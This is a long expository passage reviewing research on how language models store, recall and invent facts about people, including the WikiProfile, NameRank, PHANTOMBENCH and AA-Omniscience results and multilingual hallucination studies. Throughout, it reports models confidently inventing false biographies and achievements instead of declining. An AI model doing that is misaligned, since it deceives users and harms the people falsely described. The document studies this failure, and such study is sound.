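| GPT-5 | 62% | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 9% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10% | 4% | 29% | 57% |

(Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Calderon and colleagues report that the leading models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, though GPT-5.2 had stored only 92%. They also report that the leading models could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts without extended reasoning. Their detailed results give 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. Most of these models' errors on WikiProfile were recall failures.

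The difference between popular and rare facts also came mainly from recall. The researchers compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without extended reasoning, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. It therefore stored and recalled about 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones, a difference of 24 points. Storing rare facts as often as popular ones would have reduced that difference by only about three points. In other leading models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

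Small models showed a different pattern. For the three smallest Gemma models, the recall gap was not substantially larger than the storage gap.

### What extended reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason at length, extended reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled directly. It produced right answers for fewer than 20% of the facts that were not stored. Reasoning helped more with rare facts than with popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall of stored facts rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to about 12.

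With reasoning, the models gave the right answer more consistently when Calderon and colleagues repeated a question, so the gains did not come only from more varied guesses. Prompting the smaller Gemma models to reason step by step made them less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training.

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a birthplace or a band member, since there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes. One is the additional computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on 1,000 difficult factual questions rose from 21% without reasoning to 26%. On another 1,000 questions, which were more formulaic, it rose from 46% to 55%. Beyond a certain length, further repetition made the answers worse.

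The other cause is that related facts help a model recall the one it needs. The team extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the list to the same model with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

That mechanism can also produce errors. When the model invented facts during its reasoning, its final answer was substantially more likely to be false. A model will probably have fewer true facts about an obscure person to start from, so extended reasoning may help less there than WikiProfile's results suggest.

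### How far to trust the distinction

WikiProfile's scoring accounts for part of the gap between storage and recall. It counts a fact as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 83% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but only about 65% when all four answers had to be correct. Someone who asks only the direct question would therefore see about half as many recall failures as the 65% figure implies.

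The storage test is also lenient, because it gives a model a passage of about 100 words, which is much more to go on than a bare question. Calderon and colleagues screened out answers that the passage made easy to guess, but the passage may still have narrowed the options.

A model may not store a fact as a single item. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) disabled parts of models and found that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks. A model could therefore complete a sentence from Wikipedia without having stored the fact in a form it can use to answer a question. In that case, more reasoning might not help, but training on questions might.

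Other experiments support the distinction. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training reduced a model's score on open trivia questions from 63% to 44% while barely changing its multiple-choice results. The model had apparently become worse at producing facts that it still recognized. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made a model reliably produce facts that it had rarely produced before, without teaching it new ones. But this works only if the model already produces the right answer occasionally.

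These results may be compatible if storage is a matter of degree. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) suggest that models store more facts than they can keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. This interference can obscure rare facts because they leave a weaker signal than frequent ones. A Wikipedia passage might then prompt a model to recall a weakly stored fact when a short question does not. This would also explain why rarity weakened recognition as well as recall in the authorship tests. Smith and colleagues say their data are consistent with this account but do not claim to have proved it.

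### What larger models should change

The two accounts have different implications for larger models. The seen-once bound does not depend on model size, so a larger base model trained on the same text would have the same minimum error rate. More text might not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many long-tailed collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. If recall is the main problem, increasing model size should help little once models have stored nearly everything, and further progress should come from reasoning and better training.

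Calderon and colleagues find support for the second prediction in the Gemma 3 models. Between the versions with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rose. The larger model had more unrecalled facts mainly because it had stored many more facts in total. The chance that a model recalled a stored fact without reasoning rose from about 6% to 47%. This suggests that scaling does improve recall, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that it does not necessarily do so.

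Larger models also keep improving on rare material outside WikiProfile. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the results from 0 to 1 for authenticity and relevance. Scores were higher for larger models and for topics with more publications. On their fitted curve, making a model ten times larger raised the score about as much as a thousandfold increase in publications on the topic. The median citation count of correctly recalled references was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model correctly recalled more obscure work.

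Covering the rarest topics through size alone would take much larger models, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. They extrapolated that figure from far smaller models, and they can't tell from their method whether a model never stored the missing references or stored them but didn't recall them.

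Evidence from Li casts some doubt on the idea that better training is already helping models recall more of what they store. If it were, newer models should correctly answer more questions about rare facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that an arbitrary fact takes up a minimum amount of space that no method can eliminate. Even if a model can narrow a founding year to the last five centuries, it needs about nine bits to specify the year, and estimates of storage capacity range from two to four bits per parameter.

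### People without a Wikipedia article

WikiProfile provides no evidence about people who don't have a Wikipedia article. Calderon and colleagues were looking for facts that models were likely to have stored, and they chose Wikipedia because developers probably give it priority in training. Other websites copy Wikipedia, so statements from even its least viewed pages may appear many times in the training text. The 94.5% storage rate for these "rare" facts doesn't show what a model has stored about a shopkeeper whose name appears once in the minutes of a council meeting.

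If the training text never gives the shopkeeper's birthday, the model has nothing to recall, and extended reasoning can only produce a better-argued guess. If a few documents do give it, then under the recall account a large model may have stored it, and reasoning will sometimes retrieve it. Most people have no article about them, so it matters a great deal which case is more common among them.

Tests that go beyond Wikipedia find frequent failures but don't identify the cause. Li asked models to name each computer scientist's subfield and something verifiable, such as a paper or a coauthor. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't do this reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also tests whether models recognize working academics, as well as people in industry whom citation databases don't cover.

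Improvement from one model to the next doesn't show the cause either. Li describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. The newer model may have been trained on more text about the contest, stored more of that information or recalled it better.

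An experiment with an open training corpus could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would choose people without Wikipedia articles, count the documents that state a given fact about each one, and then ask a model trained on that corpus about those facts, both with and without extended reasoning. If recall is the main obstacle, reasoning should often recover facts that only two or three documents state. If the model never stored those facts, reasoning should help barely more than it does with facts that no document states.

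## Whether a model that does not know a person says so or invents

A model that lacks the facts about a person can decline to answer. A reply such as "I don't recognize this name" leaves the user without information, but it doesn't attribute a false degree or conviction to anyone. Models differ greatly in how often they decline, and the same model may decline one question about an unfamiliar person and invent an answer to the next.

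### How many models recognize a name

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (July 2026), Li and Noah Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, including scientists, actors, student prizewinners and software tools. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 to small open models such as Gemma 3 4B, and all answered from memory. In each prompt, the researchers gave a name and a short description, such as the person's job, employer and field, and asked what the model knew. They also told the model to reply "unknown" if it did not recognize the name.

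Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each reply with a reference profile. It counted a reply as recognition only if the reply contained at least one specific, true fact that was hard to guess and did not follow from the description. General praise for a professor's research would not count, nor would an accurate biography of someone else with the same name. The resulting score, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognized the name.

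Li and Shi also included 45 fictional entries, among them researchers, company founders and medalists. The fictional people and artifacts scored 0.01 on average, so lucky guesses can't account for much of a real person's score.

| Group | NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
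| Gold medalists, International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Fictional people and artifacts | 0.01 |

(A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

On this measure, gold medalists in the world's best-known mathematics contest for schoolchildren score lower than people with ordinary research careers. Li and Shi argue that models learn names attached to papers, tools and companies, while medals and long contributor lists generate little text about any one person. Even a successful tool may do little to raise its creator's score. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Among computer science faculty, men scored somewhat higher than women.

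The order of the groups is more reliable than their scores. Three models judged the same sample of replies and ranked the groups in nearly the same order, but Gemini counted 42% of the replies about working researchers as recognition, while GPT-5.1 counted 18%.

### Replies that neither recognize nor decline

Models replied "unknown" more often about the groups they recognized less, as a cautious model should. But while 84,518 replies showed recognition, another 43,831 neither showed recognition nor declined to answer. If these counts cover all 168,660 replies (4,685 names × 36 models), the remaining 40,000 or so were abstentions. In that case, the models answered about half the time when they did not recognize the name, although the prompt allowed them to reply "unknown".

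Some of those 43,831 replies were vague or only restated the description, so they were not confabulations. But a reply with one true fact counts as recognition even if the sentences around it are false, so some confabulations must be among the 84,518. The count of unrecognized replies is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models confabulated, and it probably misses many falsehoods about people on whom the models have only a little information.

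Li and Shi also describe a split between models that the average does not show. One cluster often declines to answer, while another never declines and always supplies a confident biography. Whether a chatbot declines to describe an obscure person may therefore depend more on which chatbot is used than on any fact about the person.

The invented biographies are hard to spot because they usually place the person in the right field. Li and Shi scored how close each reply was in meaning to the reference profile, on a scale where 1 is identical. Replies in which the model recognized the person averaged 0.88 and the rest averaged 0.80, but the scores overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate the two groups. The most misleading replies were entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

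Among 258 news events, the models recognized those in the tenth with the least viewed Wikipedia articles 61% of the time, declined to answer 12% of the time, and did neither in the other 27% of replies. For the most viewed tenth, the figures were 95%, 1% and 4%. When the models failed to recognize an event, they were somewhat more likely to decline if it was in the least viewed tenth (31%) than in the most viewed (20%). This difference was far too small to offset the drop in recognition.

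### Asking a model how well it knows a name

One possible safeguard is to ask the model whether it knows a person before asking for facts about them. Li and Shi tested a version of this on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by showing each model thousands of pairs of names and asking which of the two it knew more about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognized neither.

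The rankings mostly reflected general fame. They correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of the 36 models that knew each name, and the three models' rankings agreed with one another at about 0.9. Among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with how well it had described them earlier (between −0.09 and 0.04). A model asked how well it knows somebody therefore seems to report how well known that person is. The near-zero correlations may exaggerate the problem, because each name had only one graded reply, and the grade depended partly on how detailed the reference profile was.

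The models were much better at rejecting names they did not know. In 684 pairs of a fictional name and a real name that the model knew, a model preferred the fictional name only once. Other pairs combined a name that the model knew with a more famous one that it had failed to recognize. The models claimed to know the more famous name better in at most 9% of these pairs, and often answered that they recognized neither. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, but the results suggest that fame distorts how models rank familiar names more than it leads them to claim knowledge of unfamiliar ones.

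Leading models can thus often identify an unfamiliar name when asked only whether it is familiar. They sometimes write the biography anyway, partly because of how they process the request internally.

### Signals of familiarity with a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for a signal that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many components that each tend to respond to one kind of thing. They asked the small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

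In all four categories, some components responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one activated for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". These signals appear about a third of the way through the layers, after the model combines the pieces of the name. Later parts of the model normally carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and the "unknown" signal weakens that transfer.

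The team then changed the signals in the chat version of the model. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the signal from the model's parameters greatly reduced its refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal had a weaker effect overall, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

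Ferrando and colleagues found these signals in the base model, before any training to decline questions. Later training apparently connected an existing signal to declining.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report signs of a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with circuits that track what the model knows. As *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarizes the finding, the model declines by default, and features that respond to known names suppress the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are its successes.

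This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between known and unknown, so their data can't show how often this happens.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, on famous, obscure and invented names of athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The model's internal activity differed between famous and obscure names before it began to answer. When one famous and one obscure name were picked at random, a score based on that activity ranked them correctly at least 96% of the time.

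The signal barely affected what the models wrote. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention the option of declining, but ordinary users don't mention that option either.

Familiarity didn't make the answers reliable. Of 42 famous athletes, the largest model described 19 correctly in all five attempts, and the smallest described none. A more lenient standard, which allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised these numbers to 33 and 6. The small models usually identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The signal for familiarity was already near its maximum in the smallest model, while accuracy kept rising with size.

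Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for people's expectation that they would recognize an answer they can't recall. Calderon and colleagues compare this feeling to the facts that models recognize but fail to produce, without claiming that the underlying processes are alike. The feeling often makes a person pause, but a model has to learn in training to stop when a name is familiar and it has no fact to go with it.

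### Why training favors a guess

Training often teaches models to guess when they don't know. As OpenAI's birthday example showed, if a test counts only right answers, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. The same incentive applies whenever a developer selects the version of a model with the most right answers, or rewards right answers during training and treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know."

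Charging for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right should expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any chance at all justifies a guess. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is at least 90% sure. A random guess at a birthday loses 0.99 points on average under the one-point penalty.

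A penalty helps only if the model can estimate *p*. The familiarity signals help it do so for a name that was not in its training data, but much less for a name it has only partial information about.

### Questions about things that do not exist

One way to measure guessing on its own is to ask a model questions that have no right answer because their subjects are made up. For PHANTOMBENCH, Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 names and terms, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and "levamisole dermatitis", by recombining pieces of real ones. They kept only combinations with no match in the large open corpus they searched, and they counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

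The wording of the question had a large effect. Six widely used open models wrongly accepted that an invented thing existed 16% of the time when asked whether it did, but supplied a meaning for it 33% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was far wider for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on its low reasoning setting. It failed to abstain on 5% of questions about whether an invented event, institution or other named entity existed, but on 80% of questions about where it was located or took place.

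A user who asks where somebody studied or why she left her last job makes the same kind of assumption. NameRank's prompts also assumed that the person existed, but they explicitly allowed "unknown" as a reply. Everyday questions about obscure people usually make the assumption without offering that option, so they may lead models to invent more than NameRank's prompts did.

Models also differed widely. Averaged over the whole test, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7% of the time. Larger models did not always abstain more often. When asked where an invented entity was located, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to abstain 4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one 36% of the time. This may be partly because a larger model has more material from which to build a plausible answer.

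Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare real concepts (at most 15 matches in the corpus) and 0.32 with those on common concepts. A model that abstains more often on invented concepts thus tends to abstain more often on rare real ones.

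The comparison is limited as evidence about people. Jung and Gonen left people out of the test, and the leading developers have since released better models than the ones they used. An answer about a rare concept may also be right, whereas any specific claim about an invented one is false. The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, so some of them were cautious in general.

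### Confidence added after initial training

An assistant could often avoid inventing facts by declining to answer when it gives its own answer a low probability. This works only if false answers get lower probabilities than true ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, weakens this relationship between probability and truth.

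One study compared base and assistant versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions, more than half of them from PopQA. It counted an error as confident if the model gave the words of its false answer an average probability of at least 95%, so "confident" describes the model's internal probabilities rather than the tone of its prose. The base models made such errors on 0.2 to 0.5% of questions, and the assistant versions on 2.5 to 9.3%.

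Tülu 3's developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and published a version from every stage of training, so errors can be compared between stages. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 852 in the finished assistant. Confident right answers also rose, so the error count alone exaggerates the loss of reliability.

| Version of the model | Confident answers, as a share of all answers | Wrong answers, as a share of confident ones |
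|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 4% |
| After training on example replies | 14% | 8% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 24% | 12% |
| After rewards for verifiably right answers | 28% | 13% |

The finished assistant was confident about four times as often as the base model, and its confident answers were wrong about three times as often. Together these changes account for the nearly fourteenfold rise in confident errors.

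The confident errors were concentrated among subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, rather than among the most or least viewed. This fits the idea that confident errors are most likely with names a model has only partly learned, although the range is wide and includes very different degrees of obscurity.

Asking again would often fail to expose these errors, because a false answer that stays the same looks like knowledge. When Huang and colleagues repeated the questions with some randomness in the answers, the model gave the same false name again for 68% of the confident errors. With the chatbot that gave Adam Kalai three different birthdays, the uncertainty was apparent to anyone who asked more than once, because the answer changed.

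Telling Llama 3 8B to reply "I do not know" when unsure didn't help much either. The instruction removed only 6% of the model's confident errors, and it also removed 35% of its right answers.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Some of the paper's tables give conflicting numbers of confident errors, and they even differ on whether the assistants were more or less accurate than the base models. In the main prompts, the models were told to give "only the entity name", which discourages abstention. The models also had at most 15 billion parameters.

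### What the newest models do

Recent commercial models show that capable assistants can learn to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' test, scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. In November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the new edition, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. An easier test can't explain the improvement, because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

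Much of the improvement across Google's models came from abstaining more often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the original questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of errors among the questions a model does not answer correctly. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the new edition of the benchmark.

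| Model | Right | Wrong | Errors when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (original edition) | 54% | about 40% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

(The approximate figures follow from the published scores and rates.)

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones. So two of the strongest models available in late 2026 behave very differently when they don't know the answer. Their developers presumably weighed answering against abstaining differently. Someone with little written about them is at greater risk of false claims from the model that answers more readily.

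AA-Omniscience covers professional fields such as law, health and software engineering, so it doesn't show how these models handle a private person's name. An informal test by the researcher Martin Monperrus provides limited evidence on that. He asked many models about himself between 2025 and early 2026. GPT-5.1 made two false claims and Claude Opus 4.5 made none. A version of Qwen3 replied that there was no widely recognized figure of that name, which he accepted as true but counted as a different kind of failure.

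### When obscurity protects a person

Obscurity best protects people from false claims when the model has no trace of the name, its developer has trained it to decline, and the question allows it to. It probably protects most of the engineers named on the GPT-5 system card when the model is cautious. A model that always answers gives them no such protection and will give the most false answers about the most obscure people.

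With a cautious model, the greatest danger may lie in between. Suppose such a model had the following rates for three people, where the first two columns again multiply to give the third:

| | Fails to get right | Errors when not correct | Errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper the model has never met in text | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| A town councillor it has met a few times | 60% | 70% | 42% |
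| A senator | 10% | 80% | 8% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the mechanism. The councillor's name is familiar enough to suppress a refusal, but the model lacks most of the facts about her. The same could happen with a shopkeeper who has a common name, because text about other people makes the name familiar.

There is still little direct evidence for this peak. Bielik's invented sporting titles and the spread of confident errors in Huang and colleagues' study are consistent with it. NameRank's news events show no peak, since replies that neither recognized the event nor declined to answer fell fairly steadily from the least viewed events to the most viewed. But all of those events had Wikipedia articles, and the models recognized even the least viewed 61% of the time, so the sample contains nothing as obscure as the shopkeeper. Locating the peak would require counting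 each model's right, wrong and declined answers about people at every level of recognition.

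## Whether the language of the question changes the rate

Most tests of confabulation use English questions, so they don't measure how often models make false claims when asked in Bengali or Icelandic. One claim is that models answer the same question falsely more often in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training or testing models. A separate claim is that models are less accurate about subjects local to that language's speakers, such as a regional politician, whatever the language of the question. Researchers can test the first claim by asking identical questions in several languages, and the second by comparing answers about local and foreign subjects within one language.

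### Two studies that disagree

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to models from six open families. After adjusting for answer length, they found no correlation between a language's error rate and the amount of text it has online. By contrast, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that errors on a test called MultiWikiQHalluA were most common in Icelandic, followed by Danish, German and English.

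| | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 30, not including English | English, German, Danish, Icelandic |
| Models | 11, with 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Task | Answer at length from memory | Answer from a supplied passage |
| Unit | Share of tokens that are false | Share of tokens, and share of answers with at least one flagged token |
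| Correction for the detector's mistakes | Yes | No |

### Thirty languages, answered from memory

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues picked articles of at least 2,000 characters from each language's Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write questions about them in that language. Checking every answer by hand would have cost too much, so they trained a language model as a detector to compare answers with the Wikipedia text and flag false or unsupported tokens. For training data, they had GPT-4 insert errors into about 30,000 English examples, then machine-translated these into all 30 languages.

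The team then measured the detector's own mistakes. GPT-4 wrote new passages in each language, inserted errors and marked where they were. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, human readers marked the errors as well. The estimated error rate is

rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

*H* is the number of tokens the detector flags and *N* is the total number of tokens. *P*, the precision, is the share of flagged tokens that are false. *R*, the recall, is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. Suppose it flags 600 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. Then 480 of the flagged tokens are false, and these are 60% of all the false tokens, so the estimate is 800 false tokens, or 8% of the total.

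Average rates for the 11 models ranged from 7% to 12%. Rates by language ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false tokens in total, but the share of false tokens was no higher.

The Hebrew figure is doubtful. The detector's recall in Hebrew was 33%, the lowest of any language, so the correction multiplies the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 in Sindhi. This implies the detector flagged roughly 7% of Hebrew tokens and 5% of Sindhi ones. Most of the difference between the languages with the highest and lowest rates therefore comes from the correction.

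The accuracy of the correction depends on the passages used to calculate it. In German, using the human markings instead of GPT-4's lowers the estimated rate by about a quarter, and in Arabic it raises the rate by about a tenth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend GPT-4's markings because the two sets of estimates correlate at 0.83. Some of that correlation arises because both sets start from the same counts of flagged tokens. All five languages with human markings have plenty of text online, so the comparison provides little evidence about Sindhi or Urdu.

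The choice of languages also limits the result. The team left out some low-resource languages, such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them badly. It also left out English, which has the most text. Without both ends of the range, a correlation is harder to see.

The subjects also differed between languages. In a small Wikipedia, a larger share of the long articles may be about world-famous subjects, which would make its questions easier, or about local subjects, which would make them harder. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the language with the effect of the subject.

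### Four languages, answered from a passage

Thoresen and Smart gave each model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. They counted a statement as an error if the passage didn't support it. The model doesn't need to know anything about the subject beforehand, so the test mainly measures how well it reads and writes the language.

Their detector is a much smaller model, trained separately for each language on correct answers and on false versions written by GPT-5-mini. The smallest of the five tested models, Qwen3-0.6B, did far worse than the rest:

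| Language | Tokens flagged, smallest model | Tokens flagged, other four | Answers flagged, smallest model | Answers flagged, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 1–2% | 7% | 1–3% |
| German | 9% | 3–5% | 17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 17% | 7–8% | 52% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 15–20% | 60% | 18–27% |

These are raw counts of what the detector flagged. In tests on known answers, it labeled about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German. Its error rate of about 10% in Danish is higher than the 7 to 8% of Danish tokens it flagged for the four larger models, so false alarms could account for many of those flags. But since the detector was equally accurate in both languages, its mistakes probably don't explain why Danish came out worse than German.

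The Icelandic result is less certain because the published accuracy figures cover only Danish and German. Thoresen and Smart warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages, where its training data is noisier.

They also point out that models split words from low-resource languages into more tokens. This matters most for the share of answers flagged, because each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of tokens at random, a correct answer of five tokens has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, while the same answer split into ten tokens has about an 18% chance.

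### How the designs could produce opposite results

A model that is weak in Icelandic may misread a passage or garble its answer, and a reading test counts both as errors. When the same model writes freely from memory, it can make vague statements that are hard to get wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured whether the text was correct, but not how much it covered.

Measuring errors by token can hide a difference between languages in the share of claims that are false. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer in German that makes ten specific claims, two of them false, and a 100-token answer in Sindhi that makes two specific claims, one of them false. If each false claim is eight tokens long, 8% of the tokens are false in both languages, but 20% of the German claims are false, compared with 50% of the Sindhi ones.

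A model that answers "I don't know" more often in one language will also have a lower error rate there, because these replies add tokens without adding errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model and found that 5% were abstentions, but their main results don't report these separately.

The two studies also differ in how they handle the detector's mistakes. Correcting for missed errors raised the Hebrew rate, while correcting for false alarms could lower the Icelandic one. German is the only language in both studies, so they don't directly contradict each other about any low-resource language. Neither study had models answer the same questions from memory in every language, which the first claim requires.

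### Whether the detector gets worse too

A hallucination detector is usually a language model itself, so it may be worse in the same languages as the models it checks. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, using the same questions translated across English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They asked four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for the capital, country or official language of various places, and also used multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities.

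Their most successful detectors were small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activity and estimated whether its answer was wrong. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A perfect detector scores 100 and a coin toss scores 50. These are the averages for questions about capitals, with a detector that read the models' attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones:

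| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Detector trained in the same language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| Detector trained only in English | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |

(Some figures follow from the published averages and percentage changes.)

The models' accuracy fell by about two thirds between English and Urdu, while the score of the detector trained in the same language fell by only an eighth. Datta and colleagues conclude that performance drops much less for detectors than for the models. However, this comparison understates the detector's loss, because its score can't usefully fall below 50. Measured from 50, the score fell from 30 points to 20, a loss of one third, which is still much smaller than the models' loss.

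A detector trained only on English did little better than chance in Urdu. A detector trained on all five languages came within three points of the detectors trained on a single language. Whether a detector works in a low-resource language thus depends heavily on having training examples in that language.

This is mildly reassuring about the two disputed studies, since both trained their detectors on examples in every language they measured. But those detectors compared text with a passage and had no access to the answering model's internal activity, so the results may not apply to them.

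Other evidence suggests that models do judge text less accurately in languages other than English. In *Halluverse-M³*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of texts, each an original and a version with one inserted error, and asked them to name the type of error. Every model did best in English and worst in Hindi. On question answering, GPT-4o scored 89% in English and 81% in Hindi, while Mistral-7B scored 66% and 57%. The task didn't test whether models could detect an error, so these scores don't measure how often they miss one. In *AfrIFact* (2026), models also checked facts less accurately in African languages than in English, although GPT-5.2 did much better than the others.

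A weaker detector can bias the results in either direction. If it misses more errors in a language, the measured rate of false claims in that language will be too low, and if it flags more true claims as false, the rate will be too high. Researchers therefore need to publish how often the detector makes each kind of mistake in every language they compare.

### The same facts in different languages

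Datta and colleagues' accuracy figures also directly support the first claim. In one of their examples, Llama 70B correctly names Mertzon as the capital of Irion County when asked in English or German, but names a different place when asked in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. The model has evidently stored the fact, so these errors are failures to recall it or write it in those languages.

Grading and translation errors account for only a small part of the 45-point gap between English and Hindi. The team counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer as an exact string, so a correct name with an unusual Hindi spelling would count as wrong. But when they checked samples by hand, this rule agreed with human judgment in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in other languages. Around 90% of the sampled translations were also correct.

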